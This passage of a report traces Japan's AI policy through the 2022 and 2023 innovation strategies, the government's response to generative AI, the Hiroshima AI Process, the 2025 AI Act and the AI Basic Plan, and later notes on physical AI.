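This instruction concerned planning and spending, and did not restrict exports or place duties on companies. After adopting the sixth Basic Plan, the government had created a programme to develop technologies important to economic security, which was one reason for the instruction. Elsewhere in the edition, the Cabinet Office credits the programme with giving new momentum to research on AI and quantum technology. Ministries would now pay for AI research through both the AI Strategy and this programme, and could easily have duplicated work or pursued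 different priorities. The cabinet's broader aim was for Japan to depend less on others and to hold technologies that others needed.

The early draft of AI Strategy 2022 lists four points for the government to bear in mind, none of them about economic security. The adopted version lists six, and the fifth is economic security. Officials also added that digital twins could help protect civilians during an armed attack, and that Japan should choose "appropriate countries" as partners in data. The early draft cites a report from January 2022, so officials made these changes between then and the strategy's adoption on 22 April. The war in Ukraine probably influenced them, though the strategy does not mention it.

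Some of the council's plans for data reflect the same concern. It wanted to review the rules on data that AI learns from, partly to stop sensitive data and technology from leaking overseas.

### The talent targets and language models

The cabinet left all talent figures out of the AI passage in chapter 1, where people appear only as one item under work on data rules and technical information. The targets had not changed, and the Promotion Council repeated all of them in AI Strategy 2022, which ministries had to follow. But the targets were no longer prominent in the cabinet's account of AI policy.

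The new measures for people focused on specialists. The council considered the goals of education reform to be within reach, but the reform had mostly spread basic courses, and the council wrote that Japan had too few people to support the use of AI compared with the United States. It wanted more students and researchers to go abroad, and noted that money and language skills were holding them back. It also suggested paying doctoral students who assist with AI research at rates closer to those in industry, instead of a uniform rate for all subjects.

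In the AI Strategy itself, the council also dropped its calculation that productivity would have to grow by more than 6% a year. It gave only the productivity gap for 2019, when an hour of work produced $47.6 of output in Japan and $71.6 in the United States.

The government gave little sign that it expected large language models to become important so soon. The council had discussed GPT-3 in 2021, but the main text of the 2022 strategy does not name such models, and the cabinet referred only to natural language processing in general. The overview mentions them in one line, under data, as part of an instruction to the communications ministry to collect and build Japanese-language datasets and large language models. Officials therefore knew that Japan might need its own models, but they treated this as one of 33 projects. They were already using language AI, and drafted the English version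 of the strategy with a translation system from the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology.

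## The 2023 edition: generative AI and the Hiroshima AI Process

The cabinet adopted 内閣府's *統合イノベーション戦略 2023* (2023) on 9 June 2023, just over six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI passage in chapter 1 grew from less than a page to about two pages, most of them on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The strategy's three pillars were advanced technology, knowledge and people, and an "innovation ecosystem", according to *Japanese Government's Cabinet approves 'Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023'* (2023), a news report translated by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). AI came under advanced technology, alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

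### Six months from ChatGPT to the cabinet

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The cabinet later wrote that it was thought to have reached 100 million users faster than any earlier service.

The governing Liberal Democratic Party's project team on AI had drafted a white paper by 30 March 2023. The draft, 自民党's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), says that large language models and similar systems could set off new economic growth. The party's April summary has five headings: a new national AI strategy, a stronger base for developing AI in Japan, thorough use of AI in government, support for its use in business, and a new approach to regulation. On regulation, the team pointed to plausible falsehoods and sophisticated fakes, and argued that Japan should reconsider how closely to align with American and European rules.

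Two of the experts the team consulted soon joined the AI Strategy Council, a new government panel of experts under the Promotion Council. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, who became its chair, had told the team that AI would probably affect almost all white-collar work. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony had compared the moment to the invention of the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. The council's eight members were four academics, a lawyer and the heads of three companies. A separate AI Strategy Team brought together ministry officials under Hideki Murai, an adviser to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida.

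G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May under Japan's presidency and called for talks on generative AI. On 26 May, Japan's new AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) completed its tentative summary of AI issues, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023). The 2023 edition of the strategy went to the cabinet two weeks later.

The panel gave two reasons for the summary: anyone could now produce information that deceives people, and use of generative AI was growing rapidly worldwide. Few of the dangers were new to the government. The panel noted that the experts who drafted the 2019 principles had already discussed plausible lies, fraud with synthetic images and voices, and a gap between those who can use AI and those who cannot. But such harms had now begun to happen. For example, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon had spread online and moved share prices.

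The panel was also worried about Japan's economy. It thought Japan had benefited from the combustion engine by building a car industry, but had done badly with the internet because it decided slowly and invested too little. It believed generative AI offered another chance, partly because the technology was young and much of it was open. Some of its other arguments were weaker. It cited an opinion that Japanese people are well suited to writing good instructions for AI, and counted the popularity of the cartoon robots Doraemon and Astro Boy as an intangible asset.

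The cabinet wrote about generative AI because of ChatGPT, but it probably put international talks first in its plans because Japan held the G7 presidency. Japan was hosting a negotiation with a year-end deadline and needed a position.

### Did the summary replace the AI Strategy?

Minutes published by the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation show that the ministers of the Promotion Council approved the draft edition and the tentative summary together on 8 June, by circulating the papers rather than meeting. In 2019 and 2021, the Promotion Council had settled an AI Strategy in the same month as the edition, so the 2023 summary came at the point in the yearly cycle when a new strategy might have been settled.

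The panel stated that AI Strategy 2022 and the 2019 principles would stay in place, and that it was adding the risks and issues that generative AI had raised. It offered the summary as a reference for officials, and many of the summary's proposals are questions about what the government should consider. The summary sets no talent targets and does not list measures for each ministry. The panel also acknowledged that neither experts nor the government were ahead of others in such a new field.

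The cabinet took the same position in chapter 2 of the edition, 内閣府's *Society 5.0の実現に向けた科学技術・イノベーション政策* (2023), where it told ministries to continue research under AI Strategy 2022. The party's call for a new national strategy therefore went unmet in 2023, although the summary shaped nearly everything the cabinet wrote about generative AI.

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI) discussed and approved the draft on the afternoon of 8 June, in a 49-minute meeting that also included a demonstration of fusion research. According to the minutes, Hiromichi Shinohara of NTT wanted the government to study how generative AI might affect people's creativity, intellectual activity and values. Mutsuko Hatano, an engineer at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, said that diversity among the people involved was essential to keep bias out of AI. The cabinet adopted the draft the next day,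 which left almost no time to act on either comment.

### Using generative AI and building it

The cabinet expected generative AI to raise productivity and help solve social problems. It planned to speed up adoption by connecting data systems, training people and improving conditions for business. Ministries were to begin with trials that used only public information, because officials could leak confidential material by entering it into an outside service. The cabinet also planned workshops and small tests of whether the technology worked for office tasks.

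Its plans for developing AI were a larger change. Officials had barely mentioned Japanese large language models in 2022. Now the cabinet wanted Japan to acquire the basic ability to research and develop generative AI quickly, and it concentrated on two inputs:

- **Computing power:** Training a large model takes many fast processors working together. The panel had judged the supply in Japan "overwhelmingly" short of demand. The cabinet called for more capacity, better use of renewable electricity, including through data centres outside the big cities, and chips that consume less power.
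- **Data:** A model learns from the material it is trained on, so one that has seen little about Japan may perform poorly on Japanese matters. The cabinet planned to give Japanese companies and universities access to data held by public bodies, with attention to copyright, and to provide more data in Japanese.

Companies would build the models, and the cabinet promised to respect market principles as far as possible. The panel had warned that government must not become a bottleneck. Industry minister Yasutoshi Nishimura told CSTI that his ministry was already expanding computing capacity and promoting the development of foundation models, large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built.

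The panel argued for developing AI at home partly because a country that takes no part in development may struggle to understand the technical risks. It also warned that relying on foreign services could widen Japan's deficit in digital trade, which it put at about 4 trillion yen, and that a supplier could cut Japan off. The cabinet's own text included the danger of a cut-off, which the Promotion Council had not discussed in 2022.

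The plan's success depended on whether one large system would come to answer every kind of question or specialised systems for medicine, law and other fields would survive beside it. The panel left this open. Specialised systems would make Japan's industrial and medical data more valuable. If a single system prevailed, the result would depend mainly on scale, and the cabinet warned that competition over scale could increasingly favour the largest models. Yet the AI passage contains no estimate of how much computing power Japan needed, and no budget or date for providing it.

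### The risks in the final text

On 1 June, *Japan to promote use of generative AI while addressing risks* (The Japan News, 2023) reported on a draft of the edition and mentioned copyright infringement, exposure of confidential information, false information and sophisticated cyberattacks. All four are in the text the cabinet adopted. The table compares that text with the seven areas of concern in the panel's summary.

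| Concern | What the panel proposed | In the cabinet's AI passage? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data | Developers and providers disclose how they handle data | Yes |
| Easier and more sophisticated crime | Use existing criminal law; develop software to block harmful answers | Briefly, as a public concern |
| False information that destabilises society | Use existing law; develop tools to detect fakes | Yes |
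| More sophisticated cyberattacks | Collect and publicise cases; use AI for defence | Yes |
| Use in schools | Issue guidelines before the summer; review teaching about AI | Yes, with the same deadline |
| Copyright infringement | Explain existing law; have experts examine unclear cases | Yes |
| Job losses | Gather research; consider retraining and help with changing jobs | No |

Job losses are the one concern missing from the cabinet's passage. The omission is odd, since Matsuo had warned the governing party about white-collar work only months earlier. Elsewhere in the edition, the cabinet promised more money for retraining and for moving workers into growing industries, but did not connect this to AI.

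The cabinet also said that users could not tell what data an AI system processed, how it processed that data, or whether its answers were wrong, and that some people had pointed to risks to national security.

The cabinet adopted the panel's "guardrail" metaphor for dealing with these risks. The government would sort risks and responses by whether they involved the developer of a model, the company offering a service based on it, or the user. It would first urge developers and providers to follow existing laws and guidelines. It would also consider technical remedies, such as AI that suppresses inappropriate output from other AI. For the remaining risks, the cabinet promised to consider "necessary responses" in light of the international talks.

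This was less specific than the panel's advice. The panel had suggested that the government might press major developers directly for transparency, and that it should consider outside certification and audits when revising its guidelines. It also wanted developers that receive public support to accept more responsibility for managing risks. The cabinet left all three ideas out of the AI passage, although in 2020 it had named regulation and audits as options.

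Japan had some reason to wait before legislating, since a law drafted in June 2023 could have conflicted with whatever the G7 agreed in December. As the panel's annex shows, other governments were moving in different directions. A committee of the European Parliament had voted in May to tighten the proposed AI law, while Britain had published a paper in March on making innovation easier. Italy had suspended ChatGPT and then let it return.

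### Talent targets and the aims of 2022

As in 2022, the cabinet left the talent targets out of its AI passage. It promised only to improve education in skills and literacy, so that people of all ages could benefit from generative AI. In chapter 2's section on training people for a digital society, it reported that universities had 217 certified courses at the beginners' level and 68 at the applied level by the end of fiscal 2022. It also described a new fund of about 300 billion yen for universities and technical colleges that reorganise their departments around digital technology and other growing fields. All staff of national ministries and agencies could now take an online course in AI literacy, two years after the Promotion Council proposed trial courses for civil servants.

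The targets remained in force. In October 2023, the education ministry's summary *AI戦略2019と数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度について* (文部科学省, 2023) listed them unchanged, with 2025 as the target year. The ministry had also begun to publish the number of places on certified courses, a more informative measure than the number of courses. In August 2023, there were places for about 410,000 students a year at the beginners' level, 82% of the target of 500,000, and about 130,000 at the applied level, 52% of the target of 250,000. By August 2025, the beginners' courses had places for about 550,000 (文部科学省, 2026), which exceeded the target. These figures don't show how many students finished a course.

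The cabinet kept, by name, the 2022 aim of preparing for imminent crises, but moved it from the AI passage to a section on natural disasters. There it planned to use digital twins to predict damage and guide the response. By the end of fiscal 2022, 76 local governments had adopted a disaster chatbot, and the weather agency was using a new method to detect bands of heavy rain automatically. Both came from a research programme that began before AI Strategy 2022, so they are weak evidence that the strategy worked.

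Research under that strategy also continued. Researchers had developed a method for simultaneous interpreting at the 2025 Osaka exposition. It splits continuous speech into short units of meaning, which a system can translate before the speaker finishes the sentence. The method worked in Japanese, English, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

The Hiroshima AI Process was a series of G7 talks on governing generative and other advanced AI. It built on a summit of the Global Partnership on AI that Japan hosted in November 2022, and on an April 2023 agreement by the G7's digital and technology ministers to make their countries' approaches to AI governance compatible. Countries could keep different laws, but the aim was for companies to be able to work under them without facing contradictory demands.

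In May the G7 leaders confirmed that AI governance should follow their shared values. They told the responsible ministers to discuss generative AI quickly and report back by the end of the year. The talks had barely started when the cabinet adopted the edition in June. The cabinet could promise that Japan would lead the talks and take account of their schedule at home, but it had no agreed rules to carry out.

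The first results came on 30 October 2023, when the leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for and reduce risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The leaders also spoke of managing risks while "keeping humankind at the center" (G7, 2023), which is close to Japan's own principles. In December the G7 completed a wider framework, which extended the guiding principles to everyone involved with AI, including users. Japan later started a Friends Group for countries outside the G7, and the group has grown to 55 members. The process gave Japan the kind of multilateral framework that the cabinet had wanted in 2019, but it came about two years after the Promotion Council's original deadline and no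 country can enforce it.

### The AI Act and the AI Basic Plan

In February 2024 the government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute to study how to test AI systems for safety and to work with similar bodies abroad. In January 2025 Cabinet Office staff outlined a bill to promote the development and use of AI in notes for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau. Their outline had separate articles on the duties of the state, local governments, research bodies, businesses that use AI, and citizens. The Diet passed the bill, known as the AI Act, later that year.

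Unlike the yearly strategies, the Act places duties on companies and citizens, but it sets no fines for businesses that fail to cooperate.

The Act also provides for an AI Basic Plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and planned to revise it in 2026. Unlike the old AI Strategy, the plan is a cabinet decision in its own right and has a legal basis.

The yearly strategy still covered AI after the Act was passed. In the 2025 edition, the cabinet planned to promote the results of the Hiroshima AI Process, build efficient data centres and develop AI that reflects Japanese culture. It wanted each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer. It also planned to collect information on large technology companies' safety measures and to analyse cases in which AI had violated people's rights.

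By July 2026 the government was also paying attention to "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. In slides for a talk that month, 内閣府 (2026) compared nine humanoid robots, most of them intended for factories and warehouses. Five were American, three Chinese and one Norwegian. The list was only a selection, but it included no Japanese robots, even though Japan had based its 2019 plan on applying AI to the physical world.
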